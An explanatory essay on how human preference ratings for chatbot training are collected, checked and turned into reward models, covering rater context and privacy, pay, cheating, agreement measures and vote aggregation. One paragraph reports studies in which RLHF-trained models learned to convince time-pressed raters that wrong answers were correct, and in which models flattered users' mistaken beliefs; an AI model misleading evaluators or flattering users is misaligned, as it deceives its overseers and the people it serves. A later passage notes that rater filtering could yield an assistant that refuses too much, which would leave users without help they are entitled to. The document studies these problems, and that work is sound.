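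A persona, an invented description of a user, reveals no real person's private information and lets a developer test the same answers for a healthy student and a patient. But personas invented by models or staff may contain stereotypes or get the proportions wrong. If half the personas have high blood pressure when only a tenth of users do, the training data will contain far too many warnings. Developers can use personas to check whether raters can apply a fact about a user, but not to learn which facts are true of real users.

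Conversation history contains the user's own words and often the reason for the request, but it takes time to read. Malaviya and colleagues allowed seven minutes per example. At the $50 an hour reported for Project Lily, that would cost about $5.80 per example, or $580,000 for 100,000 judgements. The history may also include private details unrelated to the question, such as a confession, an employer's plans or a relative's illness.

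A memory summary, like those in Project Lily, is shorter and covers earlier conversations. It can also mislead, because a user who once asked about blood-pressure tablets may have been asking on her father's behalf. She also didn't choose to include her earlier conversations with a question about coffee.

A developer can limit what raters learn about a user by showing them only the request and letting them ask for particular facts. Someone with access to the user's history could then answer "has high blood pressure" without sharing the rest. The developer should also compare ratings made with and without each kind of context. If a memory summary hardly ever changes a rater's choice, there is little reason to show it.

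### What users know and have agreed to

Removing names leaves in the private facts that make context useful. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter lists eight categories that the public version masks: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Health isn't among them. According to a copy of the documentation hosted by FriendliAI, the filter often preserves context that isn't strongly linked to a person. A rater would therefore probably see "I have high blood pressure", unless OpenAI's adapted internal version removes it.

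The public version of OpenAI's filter found 98% of identifiers on a standard test. At that rate, if misses were independent, a conversation with ten identifiers would have about an 18% chance of keeping at least one. OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymisation tool.

OpenAI discloses human access, but not everywhere a user might look. Its help page on consumer data says that authorised staff and service providers may access content to improve models unless the user has opted out. Its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, doesn't mention these staff or service providers. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that they didn't think users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

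The help page also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. A user who follows this advice may leave out her blood pressure, and then neither the assistant nor the rater can take it into account. She could use a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't use for training, but then raters won't learn from requests like hers.

Constantin notes that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Anthropic's position is harder to follow. It told 404 Media that human review applies to users who have switched a setting on, but its terms, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, allow training on users' material unless they opt out. In some cases involving feedback, the terms allow training even if users have opted out. The two statements may still be consistent, since training and human review could follow different rules.

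An opt-out setting is weak evidence of consent, since someone who never finds it counts as willing. OpenAI doesn't claim to rely on consent for all the personal information in its training data. Its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* cites "legitimate interests", a basis in European data-protection law that lets a company use personal data without consent unless people's rights outweigh the company's interest. For users' own conversations, the page refers readers to the privacy policy. Article 9 of the same law gives health information extra protection, so legitimate interests alone aren't enough to justify using it.

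Filtering doesn't remove the duty to inform users either. In the September 2025 ruling that Constantin cites, the Court of Justice held that this duty applies before a company passes data on, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone.

A developer could ask users for separate permissions to show raters their request, the conversation and the memory summary. Some users would share only the request. Those with the most private circumstances would probably refuse most often, so raters would have the least context for some of the people whose needs are hardest to guess.

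## Collecting and checking the ratings

A rater can use a memory summary or an earlier message only if she has time to read it. She also needs to know the current guidelines and be able to rate by her own interpretation of the request without risking her job. Without these conditions, a developer still receives a complete set of ratings, so it needs checks to identify ratings that were careless or expressed no real view.

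### Time, pay and changing instructions

Much of the recent evidence about raters in the United States comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. AWU-CWA is a union that organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity is a campaign group, so both have an interest in exposing poor conditions. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers, including content moderators and writers as well as raters, and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably reach dissatisfied workers more easily than contented ones. The sample was also small, given that Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 AI contractors, by one estimate in The Nation (2025). The survey's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the whole industry, but the interviews show how particular rules affect a rater's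 choices.

Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of this group said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater at Telus, a company that supplies workers to Google, described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, and believed that Telus didn't pay for extra time. Another Telus rater put the company's pay at $12 to $14 an hour. If extra time is unpaid, a rater on $14 an hour who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task earns only $7 an hour. A former worker on the rating platform Outlier said that a task expired and paid nothing if it ran past its maximum time.

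The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour, far below the $50 reported for Project Lily. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Low pay for this work isn't new. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays an earlier Bloomberg report that people rating Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, earned as little as $14 an hour and worked very fast. These reports don't prove that better-paid raters understand users better. To test that, a developer would have to give similar raters the same comparisons but vary their pay and time limits.

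Raters also worry about losing their work. Only 14% of respondents found it completely clear how to remain in good standing, and 31% had been suspended at some point, usually without pay. A worker in Texas at GlobalLogic, another of Google's suppliers, described having to reach 97% accuracy using instructions that didn't cover many of the answers that came up. At 97%, a rater can disagree with the checker on only three items in 100. If she notices a hint that the coffee drinker is ill but expects the checker to have missed it, it is safer for her to give the answer she expects the checker to pick.

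Raters outside Project Lily have also complained of changing instructions. A fact-checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity of three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. A developer could test that guess with little effort by storing the version of the guidelines with each rating and comparing agreement before and after a change.

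### Specialist requests

In the same survey, 83% of workers said that at least once a month they received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Instructions can fill some of these gaps, but others require knowledge that a short course can't teach.

Google used to let GlobalLogic's raters skip a request if they lacked critical expertise in a field such as coding or mathematics, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report on internal guidance. In December 2024 Google reportedly told them not to skip requests that required specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One rater objected that the point of skipping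 had been to give the task to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change wouldn't necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

If a rating form asks for one overall score instead of recording readability separately, a readable answer with the wrong drug dose can score higher than a correct one. A rater's note helps only if somebody reads it before using the score. Ratings used only to measure a system can still affect users, since a developer may rely on them when deciding which version to release.

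### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

A bored or hurried rater can also let an AI model do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two said contractors had been fired for using AI. One of them saw it "all the time" and said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

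On OpenAI's projects, other contractors review the raters' work. To catch raters who use AI, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and work finished very quickly. One document tells these reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to tell a rater why they suspect her. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for a wrongly suspected rater to defend herself. The signs that reviewers look for mostly appear in written comments. If a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on that one, only her speed might give her away.

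A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor as saying that it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse".

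These accounts show that such things happen, but they are weak evidence of how often. "Tons" could mean 50 or 2,000 people out of 10,000. People who contact a journalist are unlikely to be typical, and the number caught excludes those who went undetected. It is also unclear whether the fourth contractor worked on an OpenAI model.

If 80% of careful raters choose coffee answer B, the reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one rater in ten clicks at random, B's share falls to 77% and the gap to 1.21. If that tenth deliberately picks the answer they think is worse, and judges as well as the others, B gets 74% and the gap is 1.05. If that tenth instead follows the same chatbot, and it always picks A, B's share drops to 72% and the gap to 0.94. The chatbot reduces the gap more than the deliberate wrong answers do because its errors all favor A. The raters who use it also agree with one another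 perfectly, which can make the data look better.

### What hurried raters reward

Even a conscientious rater who is short of time has to judge an answer by what she can see quickly, such as its length, confident tone and tidy formatting. She can also quickly see whether it agrees with the user's opinion, which makes it seem attentive. Checking a fact or working out what the user needs takes longer.

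Several experiments found raters making such mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023) showed that people noticed fewer factual errors in answers written more assertively. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) came closest to real working conditions. It gave people limited time to judge answers to difficult reading and programming tasks, and found that RLHF made the models better at convincing these people that an answer was correct, but no better at the tasks.

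More recently, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded what raters read by blurring the text on the screen so that they had to move the mouse over each part to reveal it. This is a substitute for eye tracking, which requires special equipment. Three people judged each of 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset. The study used 300 raters, who judged ten comparisons each.

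Raters often decided before reaching the end of an answer. They skipped more words towards the end, and they skipped more in the answer they rejected (about 22) than in the one they chose (about 16). If the blood-pressure warning is the last sentence of answer B, a rater who stops early may see two similar lists of benefits and choose the one with the better opening.

Raters went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases, but to the request in only 26%. The request contains most of the evidence about the user, so raters may check whether an answer reads well more often than whether it fits the request. Or they may simply have remembered the request, since requests averaged 84 words, including any earlier conversation, while the two answers together averaged about 270.

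De Langis and colleagues didn't compare different deadlines, so their experiment doesn't test the effect of hurrying. Raters who skipped more text didn't disagree more. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often, which may just mean that the comparisons were difficult. Still, some time limits are tight. Pairs of raters who agreed spent about 0.32 seconds per word on the answers, so two 800-word answers would take more than eight minutes at that pace, although revealing text with a mouse slows people down. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer.

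### Gold items and agreement

Developers can mix gold items, which are comparisons with gold labels, into ordinary work. One Telus rater described weekly quality-control tasks. Gold items work well when one answer is plainly broken, for example because it repeats the user's question. They catch raters who click at random or haven't read the text. But a developer that picks only clear cases learns little about how raters judge unclear ones, where the gold label may itself be a guess.

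Another check is agreement between raters. Because some of it comes from luck, researchers often convert the percentage to a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of comparisons, about the figure for InstructGPT's screened raters, and each chooses the first answer half the time. Two people tossing coins would agree on 50%, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters would get this score if they agreed for good reasons on 46% of comparisons and tossed coins on the other 54%, since half of those tosses would match. They would also get it if every comparison had a correct choice and each rater independently found it 84% of the time.

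The same 73% agreement is much less impressive when choices are uneven. If both raters pick the longer answer 80% of the time, they will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and kappa falls to about 0.16. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that allows for more than two raters and missing ratings. The mouse-tracking study had an alpha of 0.25, which corresponds to about 63% agreement when choices between two answers are evenly split. Its raters matched Anthropic's original choices 59% of the time.

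Raters can reach a kappa close to 1 without understanding the user, because they may be following the same guideline or making the same wrong assumption. Low agreement may come from carelessness or from real differences between raters, which a developer may want to keep.

### Repeat ratings

A developer can show a rater the same comparison twice to separate unstable judgements from differences between people. Few studies of chatbot answers have done this, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did. After the researchers filtered out poor-quality data, the study had 87 people who had compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one answer used facts about the person and the other didn't. Ten participants returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

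When ten people repeated 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). They kept their preference 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" (34 of 46) and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better" (17 of 29). Switching to "about the same" counted as a change. With so few comparisons and people, the true overall rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on clear preferences, leaving 291 pairs.

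These participants changed their minds about a third of the time, even though they were judging answers to their own queries. A paid rater also has to imagine what the user needed, so she could well be less consistent, although she might do better with practice and detailed guidelines.

The result also affects how a developer should read disagreement between raters. Suppose each rater has a usual choice for each comparison but departs from it at random 20% of the time. A rater who sees the same comparison twice will make the same choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, the same rate as in the study. Two raters with the same usual choices will also agree only 68% of the time, so almost a third of ratings could conflict without any difference of opinion.

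Repeat ratings miss errors that a rater makes consistently. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or always assumes that the user is healthy, will get a perfect score. The table shows how five imaginary raters would probably do on each check.

| Rater | Gold items | Agreement with others | Repeat ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Fails | Low | Low |
| Always picks the longer answer | Passes if longer answers are usually right | High if others do the same | High |
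| Copies a chatbot's choice | Usually passes on clear cases | High with others who use it | Fairly high |
| Assumes every user is healthy | Passes if the researchers assumed this too | High if others assume it | High |
| Spots an illness the others missed | Fails where the researchers missed it | Low on those comparisons | High |

### Ratings without a real view

A rater's answers may also be unstable because she has no view to express. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues call such a rating a non-attitude, the first of their four categories. A constructed preference, which the rater forms on the spot, reflects something of her values but might be different tomorrow. A measurement artifact comes from the rating process, for instance when a rater misunderstands the form. A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may still not be fully settled.

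The researchers propose testing ratings by repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing ratings of different items that involve the same value. Ratings that reflect a genuine preference should stay mostly consistent across all of these tests. The researchers count two ratings as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other on a scale of 0 to 100.

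They tried the first test on PRISM, whose participants sometimes scored the same answer to the same request more than once. In 44 cases, one person's scores for an identical answer and request were at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache at 89 and then 15. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive another.

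The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also sorted the cases by judgement, based partly on the type of content. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't imagine a real preference about them. But a participant might have scored a greeting low because another model's greeting was better, or moved the slider carelessly.

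The broader figures for PRISM are hard to interpret. In the main table, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) are inconsistent. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs are inconsistent. The larger set may include different answers to the same request, which a rater has good reason to score differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested rewording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. On three pairs of requests that meant the same thing, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate ranged from 5% for a harmless question about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 in one wording and 0 in another. In four other pairs, a single researcher judged one request to be worse than the other, and about 8% of the paired ratings clearly reversed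 that order.

### What happened without the less consistent raters

The paper's abstract states that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average harm ratings by over 13 points and reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. This analysis doesn't use repeat ratings. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater:

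inconsistency = variance of her ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of her ratings

An inconsistency value near 1 means that a rater's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random requests. The more consistent half of raters rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. If both groups gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent group would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

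To test verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote on whether its harm was above or below 50. Drawing only from the more consistent raters, rather than from everyone, reversed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent ones reversed it on 11. The appendix doesn't connect these counts to the 18.6%, and 17 requests would be 18.6% only if there were about 91 in total.

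The measure may also penalise careful raters. Suppose a privacy theme contains three innocent requests and two dangerous ones. One rater scores them 10, 10, 15, 90 and 95, and another scores all five at 90. If both use the whole scale on other themes, the second appears far more consistent, although only the first has distinguished between the requests. This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Removing "inconsistent" raters could then leave a developer with raters who treat every request in a sensitive theme as dangerous, and therefore with an assistant that refuses too much. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting raters this way produces a better reward model.

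They also found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by hiring different people. They argue that carelessness doesn't fully explain it either, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent.

### From harm to helpfulness

Most preference raters compare two answers, whereas PluriHarms participants scored requests one at a time. Comparing is often easier. A rater who scores two answers 90 and 70 on Monday and 60 and 40 on Thursday has changed both scores but still prefers the first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

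Judgments of helpfulness also seem unstable, since people in the memory study often reversed their choices between answers to their own queries. In the harm ratings, less consistent raters were more permissive, but that bias may not carry over to helpfulness. A developer can't infer from it whether these raters would prefer, for example, longer answers or fewer warnings.

Helpfulness ratings can also be unstable because a rater pictures different users at different times, a problem that harm ratings mostly lack. She may picture her father when she first sees the coffee question and a healthy colleague the next time, and so choose B and then A. She would seem to have no settled view, although her opinion about what each man needs is stable. Recording whom she pictured each time would reveal this. Consistency tests also can't detect raters who understand "helpful" differently but stick to their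 own meaning, so the researchers recommend interviewing some raters about how they apply the word.

A basic test of whether raters repeat their own choices is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a later session. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% adds 500 ratings and $250 to a cost of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to justify dismissing anyone. A rater who repeats her choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score between 65% and 95% on 20 repeats. With the example's 100 repeats, she would usually score between 72% and 88%.

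## Turning disagreement into a reward model

Raters will disagree about many comparisons even after a developer removes careless ratings, but the reward model has to give each answer a single score. How much information this loses depends on why the raters disagreed.

### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets that preserve every rater's judgement. (This is a different team from the one that collected Community Alignment.) In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of both answers in about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as split if raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Raters split on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters strongly preferred one answer while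 others strongly preferred the other on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and assigned causes to them. The table gives the percentage of splits with each cause. Many splits had several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Which valid reading the user meant | 20 | 22 |
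| Length | How much detail to give | 38 | 44 |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Taste | Creative style | 14 | 22 |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | Whether the request is acceptable | 16 | 0 |
| Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task | 4 | 4 |
| Answer or refuse | Whether to help at all | 5 | 4 |
| Two refusals | How to decline | 20 | 0 |
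| Errors | Whether a mistake is there, or matters | 14 | 24 |

"Errors" means mistakes in the answers, which some raters missed or considered minor. These mistakes contributed to at most a quarter of the splits, so a developer that treats all disagreement as carelessness will usually be wrong.

About a fifth of the disagreements between raters arose because the request had more than one valid reading. One user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). The first answer described itself as robust and scalable, while the second showed a database prompt and asked what to do next. A rater who pictured someone practising database commands had good reason to choose the second answer.

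Some disagreements about style are probably also about the user. Another user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. One answer brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, which suits a reader who knows some physics. Raters who disagree about length may likewise be picturing different readers, one curious and one in a hurry. Different ideas of the user could therefore cause well over a fifth of disagreements. The figures are rough, though, because the researchers assigned the causes themselves and agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6).

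Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on each dataset, using either the majority's choice or every rater's choice, and tested them on 500 new pairs of responses. Ideally, a reward model would score the two responses far apart when raters agreed and close together when they split. The researchers measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a random pair with a strong split gets a narrower score gap than a random pair on which raters agreed. Guessing would give 0.5, and their models scored 0.44 to 0.49. Two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

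Training on every vote made the reward models less confident overall but hardly changed their ability to distinguish split votes from agreement. A developer therefore can't use small reward gaps to find the requests that raters understood differently.

### What one score does to two readings

Suppose 60% of raters picture a healthy coffee drinker and choose answer A, the list of benefits. The other 40% picture someone with high blood pressure and choose B, which contains the warning. As before, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of A.

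Reinforcement learning can turn this small gap into a near-certainty. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard formula for an assistant that has been trained as far as the penalty for straying allows:

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

Here π₀ is the probability that the assistant gave the answer before this training, π is the probability afterwards, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If A and B start equally likely, the odds of A over B become exp(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, the assistant gives A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the assistant gives A about 98% of the time. Even if it had started by giving B nine times as often as A, it would end up giving A more than 86% of the time.

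Taking a majority vote before training makes this worse. The training data then contains only wins for A, and the reward model can always fit them slightly better by raising A's score. The score gap has no natural limit, and its size depends on when the developer stops training.

The votes also leave out how much each answer matters to the people the raters pictured. Suppose healthy users value A at 1 and B at 0.9, because the warning is a small nuisance. Users with high blood pressure value A at 0 and B at 1. The mean values are:

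A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60

B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

A wins even though B is far better on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value the trained assistant delivers. An assistant that gives A 98% of the time delivers an average of about 0.61, so the distortion is 0.94/0.61, or about 1.55.

The calculation assumes that one person's nuisance and another's danger can be measured on the same scale, and that the developer wants the highest mean. It also assumes that 40% of users really have high blood pressure. If only 10% do, the means are 0.90 for A and 0.91 for B, so B is barely better.

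The result depends most on the assumption that raters always choose the better answer for the user they picture, however small the difference. If they instead hesitate over small differences as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, raters picturing a healthy user would choose A only 52% of the time, because 1 and 0.9 are so close, and the others would choose A 27% of the time. A's total share would fall to 42%, and B would win. This hesitation gives the reward model some information about how much the choice matters. Clear guidelines and practice can remove that information by making raters more consistent. A wins again once raters picturing a healthy user choose it more than about 83% of the time, even if all the others choose B.

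### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. It can be the rater's identity, the instructions she followed or, as here, the user she had in mind.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college, and asks its customers which answers help them. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, financial aid for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention it less. This spares most students a minor annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford college.

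When context is hidden, standard preference learning provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the vote against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over the possible pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any answer.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short derivation. With only two answers, training settles when the predicted share of votes for A equals the actual share. With more answers, changing A's score changes the predictions for all of A's comparisons together, so training settles when they are right on average:

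average of σ(r(A) − r(c)) = average of P(A preferred to c)

Both averages are over all the sampled answers c, and a comparison of A with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is A's Borda count. The left-hand side is f(r(A)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(c)). The function f is the same for every answer and always increases with t. So if A has a higher Borda count than B, it also has a higher reward.

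With two answers, this is the same as majority rule, but a third answer can change the result. Suppose answer C gives the same warning as B but puts it after a page of detail about caffeine. The 60% of raters who picture a healthy user rank the answers A, B, C. Another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the last 10% C, B, A. The vote shares below match an example in the proofs by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

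| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

B now has the highest reward, about 0.15 above A. If all three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the assistant gives B about 81% of the time, compared with 2% before. B overtook A only because the developer added a poor version of B to the comparisons; the raters' preferences between A and B are unchanged. This happens to help users with high blood pressure, but adding a poor version of A would have raised A's reward relative to B's.

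Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this can easily happen by accident. Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to estimate how often the choice of alternatives matters. They treated the options as competing answers and estimated how much each political group valued them. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the winner for 136 (9%). These were opinion questions with a few fixed options, so the rate for chatbot answers may be quite different.

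According to Halpern and colleagues, if a developer takes a majority vote on each comparison before training, the reward model instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Answer A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it comes first. A step that looks like routine data cleaning can therefore change the winner from B to A.

The Borda count has some merit as a compromise because it favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. But it can favour bland answers. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups judging summaries. One strongly prefers long ones, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary wins, although the long and short ones each have a higher mean value.

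This happens because the Borda count depends only on where each person ranks an answer. A harmful answer ranked last counts the same as a slightly dull one ranked last. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by mean value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. In the coffee example the variation differs between the answers, because high blood pressure lowers A's value from 1 to 0 and hardly affects B's.

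Under the Borda count, raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the three-answer example, a rater who wants A to win can claim to prefer C to B, which lowers B's average. If slightly more than one rater in ten did this, A would win. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats such behaviour as a problem of designing rules that account for people's incentives. A paid rater who sees scattered comparisons has little reason or opportunity to misreport, but an organised group of users clicking on feedback buttons might have both.

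### What anonymous comparisons can't recover

Collecting more votes doesn't always show which answer users value more on average. Suppose everyone values one answer at 0. Half of users value the alternative at 3 and the other half at −1, so its mean value is 1. In another population, half of users value the alternative at 1 and the other half at −3, so its mean value is −1. If raters always choose the better answer for the user they picture, the votes split 50–50 in both populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean value from such votes.

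Raters reveal more when small differences make them less consistent, but Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons from such raters still can't reliably identify the ranking by mean value. A developer therefore couldn't have counted on B winning among the hesitant raters in the coffee example.

Anonymous votes don't reveal the underlying groups either. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same vote shares. If 60% of raters reject a warning about coffee and 60% reject one about salt, the same 60% could have rejected both, or as few as 20% of raters could have.

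Recording which choices came from the same rater recovers part of this information. If 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B, a random rater who judges the coffee answers twice has a 60% chance of choosing A both times. If every rater is nearly indifferent and chooses A 60% of the time, the chance is 36%. Shirali and colleagues show that two choices from each person are enough to estimate how much people's values vary. They use the estimate to correct direct preference optimization, which trains an assistant without a separate reward model.

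Linking a paid rater's choices would make her look indifferent if she pictured different users on different days, unless the developer also recorded which user she pictured each time.

With still more data, the ranking by mean value becomes recoverable. Suppose five raters judge each pair, three picturing a healthy user and two picturing someone with high blood pressure, and that each hesitates as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The odds that all five choose B rather than all choosing A are then e raised to the sum of their value differences:

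exp(3 × (0.9 − 1) + 2 × (1 − 0)) = exp(1.7) ≈ 5.5

Dividing 1.7 by five gives 0.34, the true difference between the mean values. But the five raters would be unanimous only about 7% of the time, and the method discards their judgements whenever they disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any method of this direct kind that reliably finds the best assistant must discard disagreements.

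They tested the idea on Anthropic's 2022 data with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. An ordinary reward model ranked answers in the same order as the true average 89.6% of the time, while one trained only on unanimous choices did so 93.9% of the time. Direct preference optimization improved from 67.4% to 71.7%. These gains are modest, and a developer rarely knows which types of user exist, let alone has a rater of each type for every comparison.

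### Keeping the split of votes

The simplest remedy is for the reward model to learn how much raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each answer's single score with a distribution of scores. They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but did not label which criterion applied to each comparison. The text explained 53% of the variation in scores in the mixed data, compared with 89% in the helpfulness part and 77% in the harmlessness part. The lower figure for the mixed data shows that the method detected missing information.

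The researchers then tested the distributional model on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one in 25% of cases. One version of the distributional model did worse, at 32%, when the researchers used its average scores. The rate fell to 13% only when they took a more cautious approach and judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. This version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

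This kind of caution would favour B, the coffee warning, because it is never worth less than 0.9, whereas A can be worth nothing. But the votes on A and B alone don't show which has the more variable value, so the reward model would have to learn that from other comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues refined the method by training on several raters' choices for each pair, including ties and the strength of each preference. On MultiPref, their model scored 0.62 at identifying pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, compared with 0.46 for a standard model trained on majority choices, and was just as accurate at predicting which answer raters preferred. That score is still far from reliable, so a developer could use the model to choose which requests to send back to raters with more context, but not to decide automatically which requests are ambiguous.

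Halpern and colleagues would preserve disagreement among raters by training a small set of reward models on the pooled votes, without knowing who cast them. For every pair of answers, A and B, the share of models that score A above B should match the share of raters who prefer A. If 60% of raters prefer A, three of five models should score it higher. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, but they prove that a small set can come close, and in their experiments such sets matched the votes better than the best possible single model.

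The developer then trains one assistant on each reward model and must decide which one replies to each user. Assigning assistants at random in proportion to the votes gives the coffee drinkers a mean value of 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.94, or 0.74, which is worse than giving everyone B. If each user can pick the assistant that suits her, the mean rises to 1. Most of the benefit comes from letting users choose, which the votes can't replace.

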